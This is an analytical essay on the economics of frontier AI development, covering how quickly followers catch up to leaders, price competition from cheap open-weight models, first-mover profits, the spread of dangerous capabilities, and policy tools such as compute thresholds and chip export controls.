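The research speeds compare the leader and the follower at the same date and the same level of ability. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because it has more compute now than the leader had then. This case changes two things at once, since the follower has more compute and also learns nothing from the leader. It would be faster still if it could also copy the leader.

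So if the leader stopped advancing, one follower that is six months behind might need a year to catch up, while another with the same lag might need less than five months. A measured lag like those Raschka and AISI report can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't show how much of a follower's progress comes from its own work.

Gan's main scenario also describes a weaker follower than Epoch AI does. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a tenfold compute disadvantage alone would leave the follower's research about 32% as fast as the leader's. That speed falls between the second and third rows of the table and implies a catch-up time of roughly eight or nine months. The 13% in the main scenario would require almost a 60-fold difference in research compute, unless the follower were also less productive for other reasons.

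### What could widen the gap

Leaders can make their knowledge harder to get, for example by defending their outputs against distillation. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, raises it to 13.5 months. These numbers rest on the same assumed inputs, but in general, the more a follower depends on the leader, the more it loses when the flow of knowledge slows.

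The difference in compute may also grow. Epoch AI expects American companies to have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, with millions of chips, while export controls and limited domestic production hold Chinese companies back. It thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may already be widening. Epoch AI is much less certain about later years, because Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China may in time make more of its own.

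AI-assisted research could widen the gap between leaders and followers even if the ratio of their compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from it perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A leader can run more copies of a strong model to write code and carry out experiments, and can use models that followers don't have. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for programming, longer tasks and generating data. Followers can use the leaders' public models for the same work, so the leaders' advantage depends on how much better their private models are and how many copies each side can run.

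In work for METR, Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which suggests that at least one leader is speeding up. Followers may soon learn the methods responsible, but the gap will widen if they can't, or if the methods need more compute than followers have.

However, the gap might widen with little change in the measured lag. Suppose the leader in the simple version of Gan's model doubles its speed, while the follower's own research and δ stay the same. The gap eventually settles at 13.5 units instead of six, but the leader now covers that distance in 6.8 months, so the lag has grown by less than a month. If the leader then stopped, though, the follower would need 17 months to catch up instead of 12. At seven times the leader's original speed, the lag would be only 7.3 months, but catching up would take almost 27.

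This result assumes that the follower makes up the same fraction of the gap however wide it becomes, which is optimistic for a developer short of compute. If that fraction fell as the gap widened, the calendar lag would grow too. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag in November 2026 shows no sign of this yet, but that figure counts only models the public could use.

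## What cheap imitation does to competition among developers

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the finished model. Each extra task then costs only some chip time and electricity. If a model costs F to develop and c to run for one task, a developer that sells n tasks has an average cost per task of

F/n + c.

With a fixed cost F of $1 billion and a cost c of one cent per task, the average cost per task is $1.01 at a billion tasks and two cents at a hundred billion. A large seller can therefore undercut a small one. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can serve every customer more cheaply than two could.

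When two developers sell equally good models, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other. They may keep undercutting each other until the price is close to c, which economists call Bertrand competition. At that price, neither developer recovers F.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described this as a general problem with research. Knowledge is expensive to produce and costs almost nothing to reuse, so once it exists, people benefit most if everyone can have it nearly free. But a company that expects to sell at that price has no reason to pay for the research. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply the first half of this argument to Meta's Llama models. One person's use of a finished model doesn't leave less for others, so giving it away benefits users the most.

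Patents, the usual remedy for imitation, protect language models poorly. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out in *Old Moats for New Models* that Google's researchers published the outline of the Transformer, that much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and that the field moves faster than patent offices do. A leader therefore has to earn back much of its investment before imitators arrive.

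### When being first pays

The invented leader from the cost identity spends $100 million on exploration and its final run together. Suppose its model sells for 18 months before a better generation replaces it. While the leader is alone, it earns a margin of $10 million a month, meaning revenue minus the cost of running the model. After L months, a follower enters with an equally good model, prices fall, and each company earns $4 million a month. The follower has spent a fraction k of what the leader spent. In millions of dollars,

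leader's profit = 10L + 4(18 − L) − 100

follower's profit = 4(18 − L) − 100k.

| Months the leader is alone | Leader's profit | Follower's profit if it paid 20% | Follower's profit if it paid 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $44 million | $4 million | −$26 million |
| 9 | $26 million | $16 million | −$14 million |
| 6 | $8 million | $28 million | −$2 million |
| 3 | −$10 million | $40 million | $10 million |

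The leader needs about 4.7 months alone to cover its costs. It may need longer to do better than the follower. Both companies earn the same once they share the market, so the leader comes out ahead only if its months alone bring in more than the follower saved:

10L > 100(1 − k).

To earn as much as a follower, the leader needs a lead of five months if the follower pays half the leader's cost, and eight months if it pays a fifth. With a six-month lead and a follower that pays a fifth, a company would make $8 million by going first and $28 million by going second. If every company made this calculation, they would all wait for another to go first.

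A small fall in the follower's cost can sharply reduce the leader's profit. A follower entering at six months would lose money if it had to pay half the leader's cost, so it would stay out. The leader would then have the market to itself for all 18 months and make $80 million. If copying cost less than 48% of the original, the follower would enter and the leader's profit would drop to $8 million.

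Even cheaper copying makes no further difference to the leader until it attracts a third or fourth seller. If enough sellers enter to eliminate the margin, the leader needs ten months as the only seller beforehand to recover its $100 million. But those followers would earn nothing towards their own costs either, so they will enter only if they misjudge the market or have another reason to build a model.

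The margins and the 18 months are invented, and the example leaves out failed projects and customers who stay with the leader out of habit. Companies keep paying to go first, although followers often release public models within a few months. Frontier customers may pay enough to make going first worthwhile, or leaders may expect a benefit that outlasts one model.

### Many sellers a few months behind

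One prediction is that models slightly behind the frontier will become cheap, with many companies selling them. Once several developers can reach a given level of ability, none of them can charge much for it. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, 20 months after its release. People comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text with its GPT-4 models by 92%, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs.

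Open weights push prices down further, because any cloud company can run the model and the developer can't stop it from charging less. The table gives mid-2026 prices reported in Fortune (2026) and in *China's cheap AI flood*, by the consultancy Sinolytics.

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
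| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 |

Chinese models further behind the frontier tend to have lower prices. Raschka put Kimi K3 about three months behind, while CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind and V4 Pro eight, though Raschka and CAISI used different methods. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If GLM-5.2 needed three times as many tokens as another model for the same task, its effective price would triple to $13.20.

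American companies have responded to these prices. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China, which used Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as case studies, found that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, its threshold for more than trivial use. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Kimi and GLM models.

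Companies differ in how much they rely on these models. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI mostly runs on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited". The Lowy Institute counts Qwen as one of 13 models the company uses.

Totals are harder to establish:

- OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, studied 100 trillion tokens of use. The share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025, as Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) relates.
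- Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading collection of open models over a year, according to the House report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads count tests and abandoned projects along with real use.
- Sinolytics says that Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026 and now process more than four times as many tokens. This can hardly be true of the whole market if, as Mozilla estimates, open models from all countries do about a third of the world's AI work.
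- A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models. The investor Martin Casado's estimate, as the newsletter Memorandum gives it, was much narrower. He put the chance at about 80% among startups that were already using open-weight models when they pitched for money.

The developers also earn little when people use their models. Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that only about 4% of the money spent on AI goes to open models, Tech Policy Press reports. If open models do a third of the work, closed models bring in about 12 times as much money for the same amount of work.

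Followers therefore face Arrow's problem too. The House report says that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The chairmen who wrote it regard this as a deliberate plan to make foreign customers dependent, but losses alone don't prove it, since American developers have also lost money while seeking customers. Stanford HAI, a research institute, found that Chinese companies were trying several ways to make money from open models and that it was uncertain whether any would last.

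Cheap models may become scarcer. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the Chinese government to let companies release basic models freely, review the most capable ones for security, and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. Buyers have an American alternative in Amazon's Ergo, which came out after the House report. That report had found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

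### Few developers at the frontier

The opposite prediction is that only a few companies, or eventually one, will be able to afford to build the most capable models. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that these models tend towards natural monopoly because they cost a lot to train but little to run, and because one general model can serve many industries. They added that chips, data and skilled staff were scarce, and that early leaders had already secured much of the supply.

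At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, for another 30%, and Google's for 7%. But GPT-4's technical lead soon disappeared, and by late 2024 the same economists described the market as fiercely competitive. They took xAI's rise to the top three within 17 months of its founding as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

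They still worried that the market would tip later. Many online platforms began with a crowd of companies losing money, and ended with one or two survivors that could raise prices. For language models, the danger is that each new level costs more than the last. The number of developers the frontier can support is at most

yearly margin from frontier customers ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier.

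Suppose the margin is $40 billion and each developer has to spend $10 billion. The market then has room for four developers. If that spending triples each year while the margin doubles, there is room for only two a year later and one the year after that. If the margin also triples, all four can stay. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Measuring costs mainly by final training runs would now understate the competitive pressure on developers, because most research compute goes to exploration. Anthropic spent more than $4 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026. A newcomer has to match much of that spending to keep up, even if it could copy last year's model for a few million dollars.

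Early revenue can help a leader stay ahead. A company with more paying customers can fund more research, and its better models can speed up work on the next ones. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. The loop favours concentration only if the leader's private tools are clearly better than the ones followers can rent.

User data may give leaders a smaller advantage. More users supply more corrections and examples, but the economist Joshua Gans has shown that a lagging company can benefit more from extra data than the leader if the gains diminish quickly enough. Korinek and Vipra note that ChatGPT users, unlike users of a social network, gain little directly when other people join.

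Some smaller developers have already given up. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024 in a deal that included a $650 million licence, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason for these deals. xAI entered the market successfully, which is evidence against a permanent monopoly, but it had access to billions of dollars, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of an ordinary startup.

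### How both predictions can hold

Vipra and Korinek expected concentration at the frontier and intense competition behind it. Both can happen at once because customers don't need the best model for every task.

Suppose a programming task takes a million output tokens. A frontier model charges $50 and succeeds 90% of the time, while a follower's model charges $4.40 and succeeds 70% of the time. These success rates are invented. The expected cost is

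price + chance of failure × cost of a failure.

If a failure costs $100 of an engineer's time, the frontier model costs $60 on average and the follower's model costs $34.40. If a failure costs $500, the averages rise to $100 and $154.40 respectively. The frontier model is cheaper on average whenever a failure costs more than about $230.

Customers can therefore keep several suppliers and divide the work between them. DoorDash's technology chief said the company gives Kimi "lower-level work". Mozilla's figures fit this pattern, since open models do a large share of the work but almost all the money goes to closed ones.

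A model can lose its place in the high-priced part of the market. When followers reach a given level of ability, the price of that ability falls, and the leader can charge a premium only for what the followers' models still do badly. A leader that stops improving soon ends up in the crowded part of the market. The high-priced part could also shrink if most customers decided older models were good enough. Fewer developers could then recover the cost of a new frontier model, even if their technical lead stayed the same.

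### What leaders own besides the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that leaders can stay dominant even if others copy their models. They draw on Teece, who in 1986 asked why innovators often earn less from their inventions than other companies do. He answered that this depends on how well the innovator can protect its knowledge and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a company needs to turn the invention into something customers will pay for. Insulin's formulation patents, for example, expired over two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

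For language models, they list six such assets: computing power for training, the ability to serve many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data that isn't public, and data from users. They think secrecy and patents probably won't keep capable rivals out for long, but that control of these assets will produce a concentrated market. New companies would then mostly build applications on models that a few large companies own.

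Later events support only part of this. Computing still separates the largest developers from the rest, but a company that uses an open-weight model can rent the capacity to run it, as Airbnb does. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, which is close to the role that Azoulay and colleagues expected for a startup. But Moonshot was a follower, and it had little control over how others used its model. SpaceXAI then bought Cursor, bringing a popular application under a large developer's ownership.

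Azoulay and colleagues also report that, after Meta's LLaMA leaked, startups and academic groups had built 30% of their new language models on LLaMA or its direct descendants by the end of 2023. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Free weights led to much new work but did not remove the leaders' other advantages.

They thought the market might avoid concentration if a "rogue" technology giant gave its models away because it earned money elsewhere. Such a company could sell services around the model, use outsiders' improvements and attract researchers who want to publish their work. They suggested Meta, but in April 2026 it did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Amazon and Alibaba now have similar motives because both also sell cloud computing, though Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

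A customer's experience with a model can also make switching harder. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that builds a product on another developer's model. The company's staff learn where that model fails and how best to instruct it, which makes the developer's next version easier to adopt than a competitor's. The developer chooses a fee and how much to open the model, from basic documentation to downloadable weights. More openness helps the customer adapt the model now, but the published tools also make it easier to move to a rival later.

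| How much the customer learns from using the model | Developer's best strategy | Fee at first | Openness | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Harvest | High | Full | No |
| More | Defend | High | Restricted | Yes |
| A great deal | Dominate | Low | Greater, but still partial | Yes |

Requiring full openness can backfire. A developer may keep its fee low because it expects to keep the customer. If full openness makes it too easy to leave, the developer raises the fee immediately, and the customer may invest less in the product. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to another supplier's model.

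DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. A leading developer therefore probably can't rely on habit to keep simple work, though it may keep customers who have built complicated systems around its model.

Even modest customer loyalty changes the result of the worked example. Suppose that after six months alone, the leader keeps $6 million of the monthly margin and a follower that paid 20% of the leader's cost gets $2 million. The leader then makes $32 million and the follower $4 million, instead of $8 million and $28 million, so going first is more profitable with these figures.

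### How leaders respond

Leaders can delay imitation by limiting who gets access. In the worked example, a leader that sells to everyone has no competitor for six months and earns $108 million before development costs. If selling only to approved customers kept the follower out of the market for 12 months, the leader would earn more as long as it kept more than 70% of its original monthly margin. Companies usually give safety as the reason for such limits, as with Claude Mythos Preview, but they can also protect revenue.

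If a follower needs the leader's outputs and can't start until release, a leader that keeps its model entirely internal for three months delays the follower by that long but also loses three months of sales. Withholding the model makes commercial sense only if it is worth more inside the company than on sale, for example because it speeds up research on the next one. A leader also can't wait long if another developer is about to release an equally good model.

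Many leading developers sell products as well as access to a model. Google and Microsoft have built their models into email and office software, where customers are less likely to compare prices per token. Anthropic offers agent-building tools, which the software company Notion uses in its own product. These tools may save customers work, but they make it harder to switch models.

A developer can go further and buy the application company. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the merger removes the fee between the two companies and encourages more investment in the product. It can also tie the product to one model when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Customers gain if experience with the model matters a great deal, but can lose if it matters little.

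Leaders can also compete directly with low-priced followers. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss while keeping its flagship models closed. This approach lets a company serve the low-priced market without giving away its newest work, though it may lose some paying customers to its own free models.

Government rules may help the leaders too. The House report recommends barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. The committees justify this on security grounds, but the rules would also remove some of the cheapest competition from those markets. The committees consulted frontier developers during their investigation, and Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that leading companies might lobby for regulation that keeps newcomers out. The House report also calls for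 a national effort to build American open-weight models, because the committees found no American alternative that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. That effort could restore some of the lost competition if it succeeded.

### If every discovery were shared

All these responses make sense only if being ahead is valuable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what would happen if no developer could get ahead. The model covers a future period in which AI systems automate AI research. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Using more raises its chance of winning a large commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer.

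A developer will accept another month of delay if that lowers the accumulated risk by enough. With three developers, Gan's main scenario gives these thresholds:

| Reason to hurry | Addition to the threshold, per month |
|---|---|
| Profits come sooner | 0.25% |
| The other developers bear part of the added risk | 0.50% |
| A head start improves the chance of winning the prize | 7.5% |

A racing developer will wait another month only if there is a reduction of at least about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. The period lasts 18 months when they race and 69 months under the common rule.

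Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every discovery immediately. Nobody could gain a head start, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models equally, so each developer would weigh the full risk of going faster.

Today's cheap imitation is far from this. Followers catch up after a delay, and in Gan's scenario a six-month head start still multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Leaders also keep much of their research private. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, which the model leaves out.

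Imitation that brings more companies to the frontier could speed up the race. In Gan's main scenario, each developer puts 11% of its compute into capability research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the model's maximum, when there are four. That result depends on how Gan divides the risk among developers. If each new developer adds its own risk instead, individual developers may slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The numbers are illustrative, because Gan assumed the 50% figure and chose the strength of the contest to match it.

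His developers also don't have to pay for research out of sales, so Arrow's problem doesn't arise. In the worked example, a follower that could copy on the first day would leave the leader with a loss of $28 million. Full sharing would remove both the reason to race and a commercial reason to invest in new models, so somebody else might have to pay for research that people still wanted.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, consider how secrecy affects two companies that can watch and respond to each other. If the danger is great enough, each may hold back because it expects the other to do the same. Mutual restraint becomes harder when a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, because the company can build a larger lead before its rival can react.

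## How fast a capability spreads beyond its first developer

The length of the first developer's lead matters to the public as well as to its competitors. Some capabilities, such as finding flaws in the software that power companies rely on, are dangerous if misused, and the faster they spread, the less time everyone else has to prepare.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out a simple model of how a capability spreads. They combine improvements in chips and methods into one quantity, compute efficiency, which relates the dollars a developer spends on training compute to the performance of its model. When efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance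 effect).

One hypothetical example has three kinds of developer: a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with a new ability, Capability X. Efficiency then improves in steps. The large investor can train a model with X after the first step, the company after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the large investor has moved far beyond X.

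Invented budgets show how long the steps might take. Suppose a model with X would cost $200 million to train today. A developer with a fixed budget has to wait

years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost).

| Training budget | Wait if the cost falls 4.2-fold a year | Wait if the cost falls 8.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6 months | 4 months |
| $5 million | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
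| $5,000 | 7.4 years | 5.0 years |

The lower rate combines a threefold yearly gain from methods with a 1.4-fold yearly gain from chips, and the higher rate assumes a sixfold yearly gain from methods. At the lower rate, the company reaches X after 2.6 years. By then, the investor's $100 million buys a model that would cost $4 billion today. The investor still spends 20 times as much as the company, so it will usually reach the next ability first too.

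The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, both of which lengthen the wait for everyone else. But if somebody releases a model with X as open weights, an individual can use it without waiting five years to train one.

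The biggest spender usually reaches a capability first, but not always. DeepMind's AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a specialised biological model of that kind could help someone develop a weapon. Small developers can also catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending can barely improve the result.

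### From o1 to a gaming card

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a well-dated example of a capability moving outward.

| Stage | Model | Date | Months since the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | o1 preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Rival developer | Preview of DeepSeek's reasoning model | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Open weights | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| One consumer graphics card | Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 29 July 2025 | 10.5 |

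The last row uses scores that Epoch AI collected. The Qwen model scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used at the time, one point more than the full version of o1. It scored slightly lower than o1 on the other three measures, for example 71% against 75% on GPQA Diamond.

R1 itself doesn't fit on one card. Even compressed from the usual 16 bits per weight to four, its 671 billion weights need about 336 GB of memory, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB. The Qwen model's 30 billion weights need about 15 GB at four bits. An ability therefore reaches the card only when a developer trains a much smaller model to the same level, and the card's owner pays for none of that training.

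In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) nevertheless concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The test scores support this conclusion better for answering questions than for long tasks such as breaking into a company network, where even the largest open-weight models are further behind.

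By late November 2026 Epoch AI had listed no newer measurement for a single card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) instead tracked the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB. The best open-weight model it could run scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. These scores are hard to convert into a lag because the index must have become harder between 2025 and November 2026. GPT-5 scored 69 in Epoch AI's 2025 data, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026. The laptop's best model was also a heavily compressed copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

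One forecast suggests that the last step, from an open-weight model to a single gaming card, is slower. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expected one RTX 5090 to match Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model six months older, so a capability would take about two years to get from the leading model to a gaming card. Osman founded a local AI company, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the wait. The growing size of open-weight models may partly explain it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and would fill about 44 of these cards at four bits per weight.

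### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that governments should treat the time before a capability spreads beyond its first developer as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

Toner's argument depends on what a policy targets. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI has a frontier target, and it can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Stopping novices from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target. That ability stays equally dangerous while the cost of obtaining it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up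 watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore wants governments to spend the buffer on defence:

- Against hacking, they could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the newest models, and plan for recovery from a major attack.
- Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens.

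Toner offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

The buffer starts only when somebody recognises the danger. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may miss a dangerous ability until a model is already in wide use, so early testing lengthens the buffer by starting it sooner. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do so.

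The gap between closed and open models may not have lasted long. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On this measure, open models had almost caught up within months of Toner's post, though a test of knowledge doesn't show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

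Leading developers can use their advantage for defence, since they have stronger models than most attackers and can run more copies of them. This should help most in computer security, where a stronger model can find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. It may help less in biology. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

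Even in computer security, defensive work can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The danger from attacks like these depends on how long it takes for a fix to be installed after it is published.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy in which a developer gives selected defenders early access and releases the weights publicly τ years later. Defenders finish deploying their protection after a random time that averages 1/μ years, and sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model after one that averages 1/λ years. If each event is equally likely at any moment, the chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers and the release is

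μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers take about 1.05 years on average. The defenders' times below are invented.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Public release after 6 months | Public release after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 52% | 64% |
| 3 months | 74% | 80% |

With these numbers, halving the defenders' time helps more than doubling the delay does. The calculation assumes that the protection works and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

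### The case for slowing the spread

Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some abilities will probably become increasingly necessary as systems grow more capable. The case is strongest where defence is difficult or slow. For example, a vaccine programme can take years, and one successful attack could kill a great many people before the programme finishes. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting such abilities before they spread.

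Toner accepts part of this. She favours limited efforts to delay wide availability, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed for months before open equivalents appear. She also concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking. She doesn't apply the strategy to the risk that AI systems escape human control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

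Toner opposes trying to indefinitely prevent an ability from spreading. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The nearest equivalent for AI is a large cluster of advanced chips, but people need one only to build a frontier model, not to run a small copy of last year's model.

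When Toner presses them, many advocates of restriction say they want a delay of a year or two. The two camps are close on this point, but they still have to agree on which policies would produce that delay.

### Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies rules, such as safety tests or reporting, to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that level, according to Pilz and colleagues.

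A testing requirement suits frontier developers because the developers that invest the most usually reach a new ability first. Requiring them to test for it gives everyone else an early warning. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of these developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

A fixed compute threshold can't cover every model with a given capability for long. Suppose a capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. After about 15 months, a new model with that capability could be trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it below a threshold set at that level. This would take about 25 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and about nine months if it fell 20-fold.

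DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with about a third of the EU's threshold for compute, even counting its base model's pretraining. Epoch AI guesses that o1, the leading developer's model, took about ten times as much compute as R1. If that is right, the open-weight R1 matched o1 four months later without crossing the threshold that o1 had exceeded.

A regulator could lower the threshold sixfold every year to keep up. After three years it would be about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the rules would cover anyone able to spend roughly $100,000 on a training run.

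A compute threshold adds compliance costs only to R, the final run in the cost identity, and only when that run is large. It doesn't raise the cost of exploration or stop a follower from copying methods or hiring staff. Distillation can easily stay below the threshold. Fine-tuning a student on DeepSeek-R1's answers took a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether the rule covers such a model depends on whether regulators also count the pretraining of the base model and the teacher. A high threshold can even exclude models from leading developers, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

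### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls raise both R and X for a Chinese developer, because experiments need chips as much as final runs do. But a company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the US Department of Commerce, targeted that route on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. It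 also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to a US company and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre, or across several that are linked and operate as one. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H800s. With that many, DeepSeek's two-month pretraining run for V3 would have taken almost five months.

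The limit therefore makes it harder to match the newest models quickly, but it doesn't prevent a V3-sized run. It may also constrain exploration less than it does final runs, since a company could in principle divide many small experiments between unlinked data centres. The limit's effect will depend on how the Bureau defines a link and decides licence applications, which it reviews case by case.

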